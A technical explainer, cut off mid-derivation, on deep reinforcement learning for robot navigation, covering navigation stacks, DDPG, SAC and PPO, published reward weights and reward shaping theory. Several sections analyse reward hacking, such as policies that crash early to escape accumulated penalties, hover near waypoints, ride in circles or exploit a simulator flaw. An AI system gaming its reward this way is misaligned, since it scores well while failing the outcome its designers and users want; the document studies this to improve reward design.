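# Deep reinforcement learning for point-to-point and path-following robot navigation, and the limits of specifying behaviour by reward

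## The basics of robot navigation and reinforcement learning

Robot navigation is the problem of moving a mobile robot from one place to another without hitting anything. Engineers usually solve it with separate programs that build a map, locate the robot on it, choose a route, and steer around obstacles. Deep reinforcement learning is another way to do part of this work. A neural network drives a simulated robot many thousands of times, a reward function scores each move, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total score. The trained network is a policy, a function that maps observations to actions.

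Designers state what they want mainly by writing the reward function. Whether a few numbers can express what they want is a general question about reinforcement learning. Wheeled robots are convenient for studying it because it is easy to check whether the robot arrived and whether it hit anything.

### The navigation stack

A PR2, a wheeled robot made by Willow Garage, drove 26.2 miles around the company's offices in about 30 hours. The only help it needed was someone to plug in its charger when it sent an email request. *The Office Marathon* (Marder-Eppstein, Berger and colleagues, 2010) describes the robot's software, whose layers are still typical of robot navigation systems.

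The team first made a map by running SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) on laser scans of the offices. SLAM works out the layout of a building and the scanner's path through it from the same data. The resulting floor plan had a resolution of 2.5 cm. Localisation then estimates where the robot is on that plan. The PR2 used a method that keeps many guesses about the robot's position and gives more weight to those that fit the current scan. When this method worked poorly, the estimate could jump by a metre in a single update.

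A global planner finds the route on a costmap, a flat grid in which the robot may not touch cells with obstacles, and nearby cells carry a cost that decreases with distance from the obstacle. To plan quickly, the PR2's global planner treated the robot as a circle and ignored how it accelerates and turns, so some of its routes cut through doorways too tightly. The local planner has to compensate for this, following the route as closely as it can while avoiding obstacles. It outputs a velocity command, which low-level controllers turn into motor currents.

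The global planner models the robot as a circle, while the local planner uses its real outline. The global planner may therefore route the robot through a half-open door that is too narrow for that outline. When this happened, the PR2 struggled at the door until its goal timed out.

Newer systems keep the same division. Nav2 is the navigation software for ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for programming robots. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes a global planner that finds a route and a local trajectory planner that follows it while accounting for the robot's dynamics. In Nav2, the local planner is called a "controller", which causes some confusion. *OpenPodcar2* (2026), a design for a self-driving research vehicle, uses Nav2 with costmaps, a route planner and recovery behaviours for when the vehicle gets stuck.

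The PR2's local planner chose its commands by simulating 60 short trajectories and scoring each on distance to obstacles, distance to the route, and speed. Marder-Eppstein and colleagues say that changing the weights on these terms can change the robot's behaviour drastically. They tuned theirs aggressively, down to 3 cm of guaranteed clearance, because the robot had to fit through doors. So a classical (hand-designed) planner also encodes what its designers want as a weighted sum. It differs from a learned policy mostly in when the optimising happens. The local planner scores its options on every cycle, using a formula that an engineer can read and change. Reinforcement learning optimises beforehand and produces a network that runs on the robot, where the formula no longer appears.

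### What a learned policy replaces

In an end-to-end system, one learned policy maps sensor readings to velocity commands, with no separate local planner or controller in between. Despite the name, such a system usually keeps some other parts of the navigation stack.

In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained policies of this kind with AutoRL, an automated search over reward weights and network sizes. Five times a second, the policy receives readings from a lidar (a laser range finder) and the position of its goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. On the PR2, it would replace the local planner and the obstacle costmap that planner uses. The robot would still need localisation to work out the distance and bearing to the goal, which in this case came from the ordinary ROS navigation stack. It would also need its motor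 controllers and, for long trips, a route planner, which normally requires a map. In *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL*, the planner builds a roadmap, a graph of positions joined by edges that the learned policy can reliably drive in simulation, and the policy drives one edge at a time.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Motion planning and control for mobile robot navigation using machine learning* and found that end-to-end methods need extremely large amounts of data, typically lack safety guarantees, and are hard to debug, since the cause of a collision may remain unclear even afterwards.

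Two tasks recur in this work. In the point-to-point (P2P) task, the robot has to reach a goal position without collision. Chiang and colleagues placed the goals of their tests 5 to 10 metres away. They expected the policy to get round a corner, but not to find a room in a maze of hallways. In the path-following (PF) task, the robot receives a route as a list of waypoints and has to pass them in order without collision. A waypoint counts only if the robot has already reached the one before it, so the robot gets no credit for waypoints it reaches by cutting across the route. The route may come from a planner or from a person with a map, and it only has to be free of obstacles. The policy has to handle any corners that the robot can't physically take at speed.

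### Two classical local planners

Two older methods often serve as baselines for learned policies. One is the dynamic window approach (DWA), which the PR2 used. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996), in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, search directly over pairs of forward and turning speed. The method keeps only the pairs that the motors can reach within a short interval (the "window"), discards any from which the robot could not stop safely, and picks the pair with the best score for progress to the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle. It drove their robot RHINO among people at up to 95 cm/s. The usual version looks only one command ahead, so it can react too late. Stachniss and Burgard, in *An Integrated Approach to Goal-directed Obstacle Avoidance under Dynamic Constraints*, sent a robot down a corridor and into an office.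 Under DWA it went too fast to make the turn, stopped, turned back and then entered, taking 48.5 seconds. Their own planner, which also searched over future speeds, took 34.5 seconds. They say they could have tuned DWA for that doorway, but that such tuning generally makes it worse elsewhere. Dobrevski and Skočaj, in *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach*, also criticise DWA's dependence on its settings and add that it does not address moving obstacles.

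Artificial potential fields (APF), which Khatib (1986) proposed for robot arms and mobile robots, treat the robot as if forces acted on it. The goal pulls and obstacles push, and the robot heads where the sum points. In the version that Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, analysed, the goal's pull is constant and each obstacle's push falls with the square of its distance. This takes very little computing, and it fails in ways that follow from the idea itself. Inside a U-shaped obstacle the forces can hold the robot in a dead end. At a doorway the pushes from the two posts add up to a push straight back from the opening. And the robot can start to swing from side to side. Koren and Borenstein derived a condition for stable driving beside a wall,

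$$1 - N V (\tau + T) > 0,$$

where $V$ is the robot's speed, $\tau$ the lag of its steering motor, $T$ the time between sensor updates, and $N$ a quantity that grows quickly as the wall gets closer. A fast, heavy robot near a wall breaks the condition first. In a narrow corridor with a bulge in one side, their 125 kg robot began to oscillate and ended in a collision. They gave up potential fields altogether.

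### The robot as a decision process

Reinforcement learning needs a formal description of the robot's situation, usually a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the world and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that the robot receives sensor readings rather than the state itself. For example, the lidar in Chiang and colleagues' simulator covers 220 degrees, so it can't detect anything behind the robot, and on the real robot the beam passed above people's feet.

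The process has five parts. The observation combines the goal's relative position with the last few lidar scans, since a single scan can't show what is moving. The action is a pair of speeds, here a forward speed between −0.2 and 1.0 m/s and a turning speed of up to 1 radian per second in either direction. The dynamics determine what follows from an action, in the simulator during training and in the real world afterwards. Hoseinnezhad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Deep Learning Techniques in Mobile Robot Path Planning*, writes the dynamics as a probability distribution over next states, because wheels slip and motors respond unevenly. The reward is a number given at each step. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future.

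An episode is one attempt at the task. A termination rule ends it, typically when the robot collides, reaches its goal or runs out of time. Chiang and colleagues trained with episodes of 100 seconds, or 500 steps at five decisions a second.

Training tries to maximise the average return, and the return of one episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t.$$

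For example, a robot starts 3 metres from its goal and drives 1 metre per step. Its reward is minus the remaining distance in metres after each step, +10 on arrival and −10 for a collision, a simplified version of an example from Hoseinnezhad. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Step | Distance left | Reward | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m | −2 | 1 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 1 m | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
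| 3 | 0 m | +10 | 0.81 | +8.1 |

The return is 5.2. If the robot stands still for one step before setting off, the return drops to 1.68, because the robot receives an extra reward of −3 and every other reward is discounted by one more step.

The discount factor γ matters more over a long drive than over three steps. A 10-metre drive at 1 m/s takes 50 decisions. With γ at 0.9, the +10 arrival bonus is worth about 0.06 at the start, so it has almost no influence on how the robot sets off. With γ at 0.99, it is worth 6.1.

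### The true objective and the reward

The true objective is the measure the designers use to judge success. Chiang and colleagues use the probability of reaching the goal for P2P and the share of waypoints reached for PF. The prompt drive and the hesitant one above both succeed, so they score the same on the true objective but very differently on the training reward. Most people would call that harmless, or even an improvement.

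Maximising the reward can produce behaviour the robot's owner doesn't want. Suppose a wall stands between the robot and the goal, and the policy hasn't yet found the way round. If the robot waits 3 metres from the goal for the whole episode, it collects −3 at every step, for a return of about −30. If it drives into the wall on the first step, the episode ends with a return of −10, so crashing scores better. Both episodes fail equally under the formal true objective, though the robot's owner would consider the crash worse. A collision penalty of 40 makes waiting the better choice at 3 metres but not at 8, where waiting returns about −80. Chiang and colleagues warn of policies that learn to end the episode early like this or exploit the reward in other ways. When a policy raises its reward while doing worse by the true objective, it is usually called reward hacking.

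The true objective can be used directly as the reward, with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, but such a sparse reward makes it hard for training to get started. The algorithm learns by comparing outcomes, and an untrained network moves the robot more or less at random. In a large building, nearly all its episodes therefore end in a crash or a timeout, with a return of zero. Stopping half a metre short of the goal gets the same return as hitting a wall at once, so until the robot reaches the goal by luck, the algorithm has no basis for favouring one behaviour over another.

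Some researchers get round this by starting the robot close to its goal and moving the goal away as it improves, or by starting from recorded examples of good driving. Reward shaping instead adds frequent, informative terms, which makes the reward dense. The P2P reward of Chiang and colleagues has six terms: a penalty for each step, the distance to the goal, collision, turning speed, clearance from obstacles, and arrival. Some are mainly hints, such as the distance to the goal, which nobody cares about halfway through a successful trip. Others, such as the turning term, represent something that the designers want for its own sake and that "reach the goal" leaves out. The learner receives only one total, in which both kinds of term count alike. Chiang and colleagues write that choosing the weights for navigation "remains a black art".

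### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test. Those assumptions are usually its weak point. Koren and Borenstein derived their stability condition by assuming small steering angles beside a long wall, and they could find no comparably simple rule for the general equation. Similarly, a proof about reward functions can establish what some class of rewards can express without predicting what a particular training run will produce.

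An audit of a reward function works out which behaviour earns the most reward under the function as written. The calculation about crashing into the wall was a small audit. Auditing can uncover a bad incentive without a robot or any training, but it can't establish whether a policy would ever find that incentive and act on it.

Simulation makes it practical to train policies, because researchers can change one reward term, hold the rest fixed and repeat the test hundreds of times. But the simulator's contents limit what they can learn. In preliminary tests, the PR2 robot made 30 simulated runs without a collision, but in 15 real runs it scraped an obstacle once, the rubber foot of a tripod that was too low for its sensors. Two decades earlier, Koren and Borenstein had similarly complained that most researchers on potential fields worked in simulation and seemed unaware of oscillations that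 appear only on a real robot at speed. Tests on slow robots also failed to reveal them.

Formal verification uses software to check a network after training. The software either proves that a stated property, such as "never drive forward when an obstacle is within a set distance", holds for every input in a given range, or finds an input that breaks it. A proof is much stronger evidence than a run of successful tests, but it covers only properties that can be written as formulas, and it holds only within the model of the robot and its surroundings that it uses. For example, a proof about lidar readings can't guarantee that the robot will stop for a person's foot if the lidar doesn't detect it.

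Only trials on a physical robot include wheel slip, delays and people's feet, but these trials are slow, so researchers run few of them. Chiang and colleagues sent their robot through a very narrow corridor four times, and it succeeded every time, but a robot that fails half its attempts would also succeed four times in a row one time in sixteen.

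## How a navigation policy is trained from sensor readings to motion commands

The policy that drove through that narrow corridor was trained only in simulation, on one 23 by 18 metre office floor where nothing else moved. Chiang and colleagues at Google generated the floor from a real building plan. Their system is a good example to study in detail because they published the reward weights and network sizes, and a later paper from the same group, *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL*, adds the learning algorithm's settings.

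### What goes in and what comes out

The simulated lidar has 64 beams spread over 220 degrees, so neighbouring beams are about 3.5 degrees apart. At four metres, the gaps between them are roughly 24 cm, wide enough for a chair leg to go undetected. The P2P policy receives its three latest scans, each with the distance and bearing of the goal, for a total of 198 numbers. These pass through layers of 50, 20 and 10 units to produce the forward and turning speeds. A network of this shape has only about 11,000 adjustable weights. Chiang and colleagues kept their networks shallow so that they would run fast enough on the robot's own computer to control it.

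The simulator adds random errors to nearly everything, with standard deviations of 0.3 m for the lidar readings, 0.1 m for the robot's estimate of its position, 0.1 m/s for its forward speed and 0.1 radians per second for its turning speed. The lidar error is as large as the robot is wide, so a policy that relied on exact readings would do badly in training. The simulator in the PRM-RL paper is also kinematic, meaning it moves the robot at the commanded speeds without computing any forces. This leaves out much of the physics but makes the simulator fast. One policy trains for 5 million steps, or more than 11 days of driving at five decisions a second, in about 12 hours.

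### Learning from stored experience

*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the learning algorithm that AutoRL uses. Deep Q-learning, an earlier method, trains a network to estimate the return of each available action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. This works for a video game with a handful of buttons, but a robot's speeds can take any value in a range. Finding the best pair of speeds would require a separate optimisation at every step, which is too slow.

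DDPG therefore trains two networks. The actor, μ, is the policy and outputs the speeds directly. The critic, Q, takes an observation and an action as input and estimates the return if the robot takes that action now and follows the actor afterwards. After training, the robot needs only the actor.

At each step the actor proposes a pair of speeds, and the algorithm adds noise to them so that the robot tries motions the actor would not have chosen. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that drifts slowly from one step to the next. This pushes the robot somewhere new, whereas noise drawn independently at each step tends to cancel out and would mostly make the robot jitter around its usual course.

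The algorithm then saves the observation $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next observation $s'$ as a transition in a replay buffer, which discards its oldest transitions when full. Successive transitions are similar, and neural networks train poorly on long runs of similar examples, so the algorithm learns from random batches drawn from the whole buffer. The PRM-RL paper uses a buffer of half a million transitions and batches of 512. With one update per step, as in the original algorithm, each transition contributes to about 512 updates before the buffer discards it.

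For each transition in a batch, the algorithm computes a target for the critic,

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s')),$$

and adjusts the critic to bring $Q(s,a)$ closer to $y$. (The primes on $Q'$ and $\mu'$ mark slow-moving copies of the two networks.) Suppose a step earns −1.1 and $Q'$ estimates the return from the next observation at −20. With the PRM-RL paper's discount factor of 0.995, the target is −21.0. If the critic had predicted −18, the update lowers its prediction a little.

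Only the −1.1 in this target comes from the simulator. The rest is the critic's estimate, which is useless early in training. The bonus for arriving enters the targets only through transitions that end at the goal. Its effect then spreads backwards, as better estimates near the goal improve the targets for positions further away. If the reward is sparse and the buffer contains no arrivals, the critic cannot learn which actions lead to the goal.

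The actor learns from the critic. Its update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_{\varphi} J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\,\nabla_{\varphi}\,\mu(s)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\varphi$ stands for the actor's weights. The term $\nabla_a Q$ measures how the critic's estimate would change if the speeds changed slightly, and $\nabla_{\varphi}\mu$ measures how each weight affects the speeds. If turning a little further left would raise the estimate, the update shifts the weights so that the actor turns a little further left for that observation. The reward never reaches the actor directly, so a mistake in the critic can become a mistake in the driving. Lillicrap and colleagues compared their critics' estimates with the returns that followed. The estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on hard ones, although the policies were often still good.

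The slow copies, called target networks, are there for stability. Without them the critic would be chasing a target that moves whenever the critic does. After every update each copy moves a small fraction τ of the way towards the current network:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'.$$

The PRM-RL paper sets τ to 0.0001, so a target network would need almost 7,000 steps, or 23 minutes of driving, to close half the gap to a network whose weights stayed fixed. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which applies DDPG to an underwater vehicle, uses 0.005, which reduces this to about 140 steps. When Lillicrap and colleagues removed the target networks, learning was very poor in many of their tasks.

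### SAC, PPO and current practice

Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps DDPG's replay buffer, but its actor outputs a probability distribution over pairs of speeds instead of a single pair. The objective includes a bonus for keeping that distribution wide, so the algorithm doesn't need to add noise to the actor's output. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. TD3, another successor of DDPG, also uses two critics, but its actor still outputs a single pair.

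Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has no replay buffer. It collects a batch of driving with the current policy, makes a few updates and throws the batch away. For each action it computes an advantage $\hat A$, which measures how much better things went than a value network had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, within limits. He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, who used PPO to improve a camera-based navigation model, give the objective as

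$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. They set ε to 0.2. Once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still gains nothing in that round. This prevents one lucky batch from changing the policy too far.

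PPO needs more training data than DDPG, but this matters less when simulation can produce that data quickly. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, trains its PPO baseline in 512 parallel simulations for 500 million steps, a hundred times as many as one AutoRL policy gets. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, finds PPO widely used and credits it with generalising across social settings and coping with sparse, delayed rewards. A simpler explanation for its wide use may be that parallel simulation produces data quickly.

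The older family is still in use. *Hybrid DQN-TD3 Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2025) tests TD3 alone and under a higher-level learner, and *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) builds on DDPG. Direct comparisons are less common. In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026), PPO reached an average reward of 5 and SAC 4.68, and PPO's best lap was 11% faster. The PPO policy also stopped exploiting a flaw in the physics engine within 50,000 steps, while SAC took almost 6 million. One racing task is not enough to rank the algorithms, but the result suggests that how long a policy keeps exploiting a flaw depends partly on the learning algorithm.

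### The point-to-point reward

The true objective for P2P is 1 if the robot comes within a set distance $d$ of the goal during the episode and 0 otherwise:

$$G_{\text{P2P}}(s) = \mathbb{I}\left(\lVert s - s_{\text{goal}}\rVert < d\right).$$

The group published two sets of weights for the six terms of the training reward, one in the AutoRL paper and one in the PRM-RL paper. It found both sets by automated search.

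| Term | Value at each step | AutoRL weight | PRM-RL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | −0.446 | −0.43 |
| Goal distance | minus the distance to the goal (m) | 0.333 | 0.38 |
| Collision | 1 on collision, otherwise 0 | −0.120 | −57.90 |
| Turning | minus the turning speed (rad/s) | 0.153 | 0.415 |
| Clearance | distance to the nearest obstacle (m) | 0.671 | 0.67 |
| Arrival | 1 at the goal, otherwise 0 | 16.081 | 62.0 |

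Under the AutoRL weights, a robot 4 metres from its goal, 1 metre from the nearest wall and turning at 0.2 radians per second receives a total reward of −1.14. This is the sum of −0.446 for the step, −1.332 for distance to the goal, −0.031 for turning and +0.671 for clearance from the wall.

With the AutoRL collision weight of −0.12, hitting a wall reduces the reward less than being half a metre further from the goal for a single step. Suppose the goal is 8 metres down a straight corridor with a wall half a metre away on either side. Driving there at full speed takes 35 steps, using the 1-metre goal radius listed beside the weights, and gives a total reward of about −39 before discounting, including the arrival bonus. Swerving into the wall at once takes six steps and gives about −18, so the crash scores better than the successful drive. With the PRM-RL weights, the drive scores about −1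 and the crash about −79.

In open space, the clearance term can make standing still more rewarding than reaching the goal. Under the AutoRL weights, a robot that stands still 1.5 metres from the goal and 2 metres from the nearest obstacle receives +0.40 per step. With a discount factor of 0.995, this adds up to about 73 over a 100-second episode, whereas the reward for arriving is 16.

The AutoRL policy still reached its goal in 89% of tests in unfamiliar buildings. The published weights may not be the ones used in training. The paper gives the goal radius as 0.25 m in the text and 1.0 m in a table, and its search procedure draws weights between 0 and 1, so weights of −0.446 and 16.081 would require rescaling. But the published weights could also be right. DDPG improves a policy in small steps from its current behaviour and isn't guaranteed to find the behaviour with the highest reward.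 AutoRL selects weights by how well the trained policy performs, without checking whether the weights themselves make sense.

### The path-following reward

A route for path following may be more than 100 metres long, with waypoints at irregular distances, and a network needs an input of fixed size. Chiang and colleagues therefore add intermediate waypoints every 1.821 metres along the straight lines between the original ones, and give the policy only the next two that it hasn't reached. The robot reaches a waypoint when it comes within 0.371 metres of it, and it still has to take the waypoints in order. As a formula, the true objective is

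$$G_{\text{PF}} = \frac{\text{waypoints reached}}{\text{waypoints on the route}}.$$

Waypoints count only if the robot reaches them in order, so a robot that misses one gets no credit for any later one. Suppose a cart is parked on the fourth of 11 waypoints and the robot passes half a metre to one side of it. The robot scores 3 out of 11 even if it drives on to the end. The missed waypoint also stays in the policy's input as the next target, and the distance penalty grows as the robot moves away from it.

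With the published weights filled in, the PF reward at each step is

$$R_{\text{PF}} = -0.035 - 0.910\,d_w - 34.158\,[\text{collision}] - 4.769\,[\text{clearance} < 0.534\text{ m}],$$

where $d_w$ is the distance in metres to the next waypoint and each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Every term is a penalty. Here a collision is expensive, and so is driving close to a wall, which costs as much per step as being more than 5 metres from the waypoint.

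The robot gets no bonus for reaching a waypoint. Reaching one makes the next reward worse, because the distance is then measured to the following waypoint. On a straight stretch, the reward drops from about −0.37 to about −2.03 when the robot comes within 0.371 metres of the waypoint. A robot that hovered just outside that distance would avoid the drop. Finishing the route is worthwhile only if it ends the episode, and therefore the penalties, soon enough.

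While tuning by hand, Chiang and colleagues found that path following was very sensitive to the waypoint spacing and the reach radius. They got good behaviour only after adding both to the automated search. They suggest that the search finds a radius that suits the robot's noise and abilities. This is plausible, but the reach radius is also part of the true objective. A larger radius makes every waypoint easier to reach, so the search can raise a policy's score by enlarging the radius as well as by improving the driving. A radius of 0.371 metres is still fairly tight for a robot 0.3 metres wide.

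*Beyond Specialization* (2026) does not use a reach radius for waypoints. In one of its experiments, a route planner computes a path to the goal, and the robot is rewarded for getting closer to a point half a metre ahead along that path.

### AutoRL's two searches

AutoRL starts with a search over rewards. In each trial, Chiang and colleagues fix the network sizes, pick a set of reward weights, train a policy on that reward from scratch, and score the finished policy by the true objective. They ran 1,000 trials, 100 at a time. The first 100 used random reward weights, and after that an optimiser called CMA-ES proposed new ones based on the scores so far. CMA-ES samples weights from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the weights that scored best. It uses only the scores, so it works even though nobody can differentiate the outcome of a 12-hour training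 run with respect to a reward weight.

During training, each policy learns only from its dense reward. The search then uses the true objective to select which reward to keep. This avoids the problem of sparse rewards, because a success rate is easy to measure on a trained policy even when it is useless as a step-by-step training signal.

People still choose the reward terms, and in the PRM-RL paper they also choose the signs and limits of the weights. The search in that paper could set the collision weight anywhere from −100 to 0 and the arrival weight anywhere from 0 to 100, so it could have left collisions unpenalized but couldn't have rewarded them.

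The network search then keeps the winning reward and varies the number of units in each layer of the actor and the critic. Chiang and colleagues search for the reward and the network separately because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. The network search produced the small actor described above for P2P, and layers of 323, 47 and 560 units for PF, a shape few people would choose by hand.

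The network search scores its trials by return instead of by the true objective. Returns could not be used to compare trials during the reward search, because doubling every weight doubles the return without changing how the robot drives. Once the reward is fixed, returns become comparable, and they distinguish between policies that succeed equally often. But scoring by return gives up some of the protection that the reward search provided. If the chosen reward gives a higher return for hovering near the goal than for reaching it, a network that learns to hover will score higher than one that learns to arrive. Checking the winning policy against the true objective at the end would catch this. Chiang and colleagues reported that score for their final policies, and it was well above the score of the hand-tuned ones.

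Other teams do a similar reward search by hand. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) set its reward coefficients empirically, using the success rate in simulation, defined as keeping up forward speed with few collisions.

### Ending an episode and choosing a checkpoint

Neither of the true objectives above covers collisions. The PRM-RL paper prohibits them through its termination rule, which ends the episode when the robot hits something, so it can't go on to reach the goal.

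The rule also changes what the critic learns. When a transition ends the episode, the target loses its estimate of the future and becomes simply

$$y = r.$$

A collision therefore gives the robot a penalty and cancels all later rewards, positive or negative. If the robot was about to collect a large bonus, a penalty of 0.12 is enough to discourage crashing, because the robot also loses the bonus. If it faced a long series of negative rewards, crashing lets it avoid them, which is why the robot stuck behind a wall in the earlier example got a higher total reward by crashing.

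Ending the episode at the first collision also takes the robot away from the places where it needs practice. In the PRM-RL paper, the car-like robot, which has to manoeuvre more, was allowed up to 10 collisions per episode in training but none in evaluation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, training lidar policies with SAC. Each collision still brings a penalty of 10 and a learning target that includes no future reward, but the robot stays where it is and tries again until it has used up a budget of collisions. The algorithm leaves the first collision-free step after a crash out of the replay buffer, so that the critic doesn't learn to treat the position after a crash as an ordinary place to continue from.

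Wang and colleagues trained ten policies with each method for 50,000 steps. Policies trained with a budget of two collisions succeeded in 80% of tests on an unfamiliar map, compared with 74% for policies trained with a restart after every collision. On the training map, the figures were 96% and 93%. Any collision during a test counted as a failure. The gain is modest, but it required no change to the reward function.

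Timeouts need separate treatment because a robot that runs out of time could have kept driving. Wang and colleagues mark only arrivals and collisions as terminal, so the critic still estimates future reward for a robot that times out.

The last decision is which version of the policy to keep. A policy can get worse with further training, so the PRM-RL paper saves a checkpoint every 25,000 steps and keeps the best of the 200. This is a sensible way to get a good robot, but it inflates the chosen checkpoint's score, because even among 200 equally good checkpoints, one will do best by luck. Choosing the best of many trials inflates the score further. Tests in new buildings, which both papers include, remove most of this bias. Wang and colleagues instead report the final checkpoint, averaged over their ten runs, which better reflects what a typical run produces.

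### The rewards of current systems

He and colleagues start from a model that has learned to imitate about 100 hours of recorded robot navigation. They then use PPO in simulation to teach it to avoid obstacles. The model takes camera images and outputs a short trajectory, which a controller converts into speeds, so it isn't end to end in the way that AutoRL is. Its reward has the same basic structure, though:

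- Arriving earns +2,000 and ends the episode.
- A collision costs 200 and ends the episode.
- Leaving the walkable area costs 10 and ends the episode.
- At every step the robot earns $1-\tanh(d/\sigma)$, where $d$ is its distance to the goal. One version with σ = 10 gives guidance from far away and another with σ = 2 takes over close to the goal.
- A small term is meant to reward driving towards the goal.
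- Being near an obstacle costs at most 0.02 per step.
- Straying from a reference trajectory costs 0.00005 per unit of deviation, and changing heading costs 0.005 per radian.

AutoRL penalizes the robot for being far from the goal, while this reward is higher when the robot is near it, so the robot has no reason to end an episode early to escape the distance term. The two distance terms add at most 1 each per step, which with a discount factor of 0.99 limits their total to 200. The reward for arriving is ten times that, so the robot gains more by reaching the goal than by loitering.

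The termination penalties let a robot that is about to hit something reduce its loss from 200 to 10 by driving off the walkable area. The designers may want this on a quiet pavement, but not beside a busy road. The term for driving towards the goal looks wrong as printed. It is $1 - \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{p})/\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the robot's velocity and $\mathbf{p}$ is the direction and distance to the goal, and it is largest when the robot drives directly away from the goal. Presumably a minus sign is missing, or the term has a negative weight.

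The smoothness term is almost negligible. The penalty for a full turn on the spot is about 0.03, while the reward for arriving is 2,000. The AutoRL weights penalise the same turn by 4.8, almost a third of their arrival bonus. If He and colleagues' robots drive smoothly, this is probably due more to the recordings the model imitated than to the reward, since PPO adjusts only an added module and leaves the rest of the model frozen. PPO alone succeeded in 2% of their simulated obstacle tests.

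Other recent rewards weight the same parts very differently. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026), which trains a navigation policy with PPO, penalises only contacts with a force above 200 newtons.

| Reward | Arrival | Getting closer | Collision | Arrival ÷ collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, P2P | +16.1 | −0.333 × distance, every step | −0.12 | 134 |
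| *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* | +62 | −0.38 × distance, every step | −57.9 | 1.1 |
| He and colleagues | +2,000 | up to +2, every step | −200 | 10 |
| *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* | +250 | +50 × distance gained | −10 | 25 |
| *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* | +20 | 100 × the increase in $e^{-0.25d}$ | −30 | 0.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | +10 | a constant × distance gained | −10 | 1 |

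The last column ranges from 0.7 to 134, so these designers clearly disagree about how bad a collision is compared with a failure to arrive. For the reasons given above, the ratio doesn't capture everything a robot loses by colliding. The last three reward functions also include a term for progress, the change in distance since the previous step, so a robot that stands still earns nothing for its position, wherever it stands.

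Designers also add reward terms for behaviour around people. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, include yielding in the reward, so that the robot learns to stop and wait when someone is close. They also dealt with feet, which had caused the one failure that Chiang and colleagues observed on their real robot. A lidar at ankle height detects a person's lower legs but misses the shoes, which stick out 20 to 30 cm in front. In their simulator the lidar detects only the legs, while the collision test uses the full outline of the shoes. The policy is therefore penalised for hitting something its sensor can't detect, and it can avoid the penalty only by keeping further away from legs.

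## What theory says a reward function can specify

Any term in a reward can change which behaviour earns the most reward, even one that designers add only to speed up learning. Theorists have worked out when designers can add a term without changing the best behaviour, when two rewards can rank policies differently, and which tasks no reward can express.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

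Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

If the goal is far away, one lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres further away. The bicycle was rewarded for moving closer but not penalised for moving away, so each lap earned as much reward as riding 40 metres straight towards the goal.

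Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Each step then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding $F$ does not change which policies are optimal, whatever the potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of shaping guarantees this.

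Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero, or the robot could keep gaining reward by repeating the loop. Potential differences meet this condition because moving a metre away from the goal subtracts the reward that moving a metre closer added, so the bicycle would receive +40 and then −40 on each lap.

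Discounting complicates the check. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

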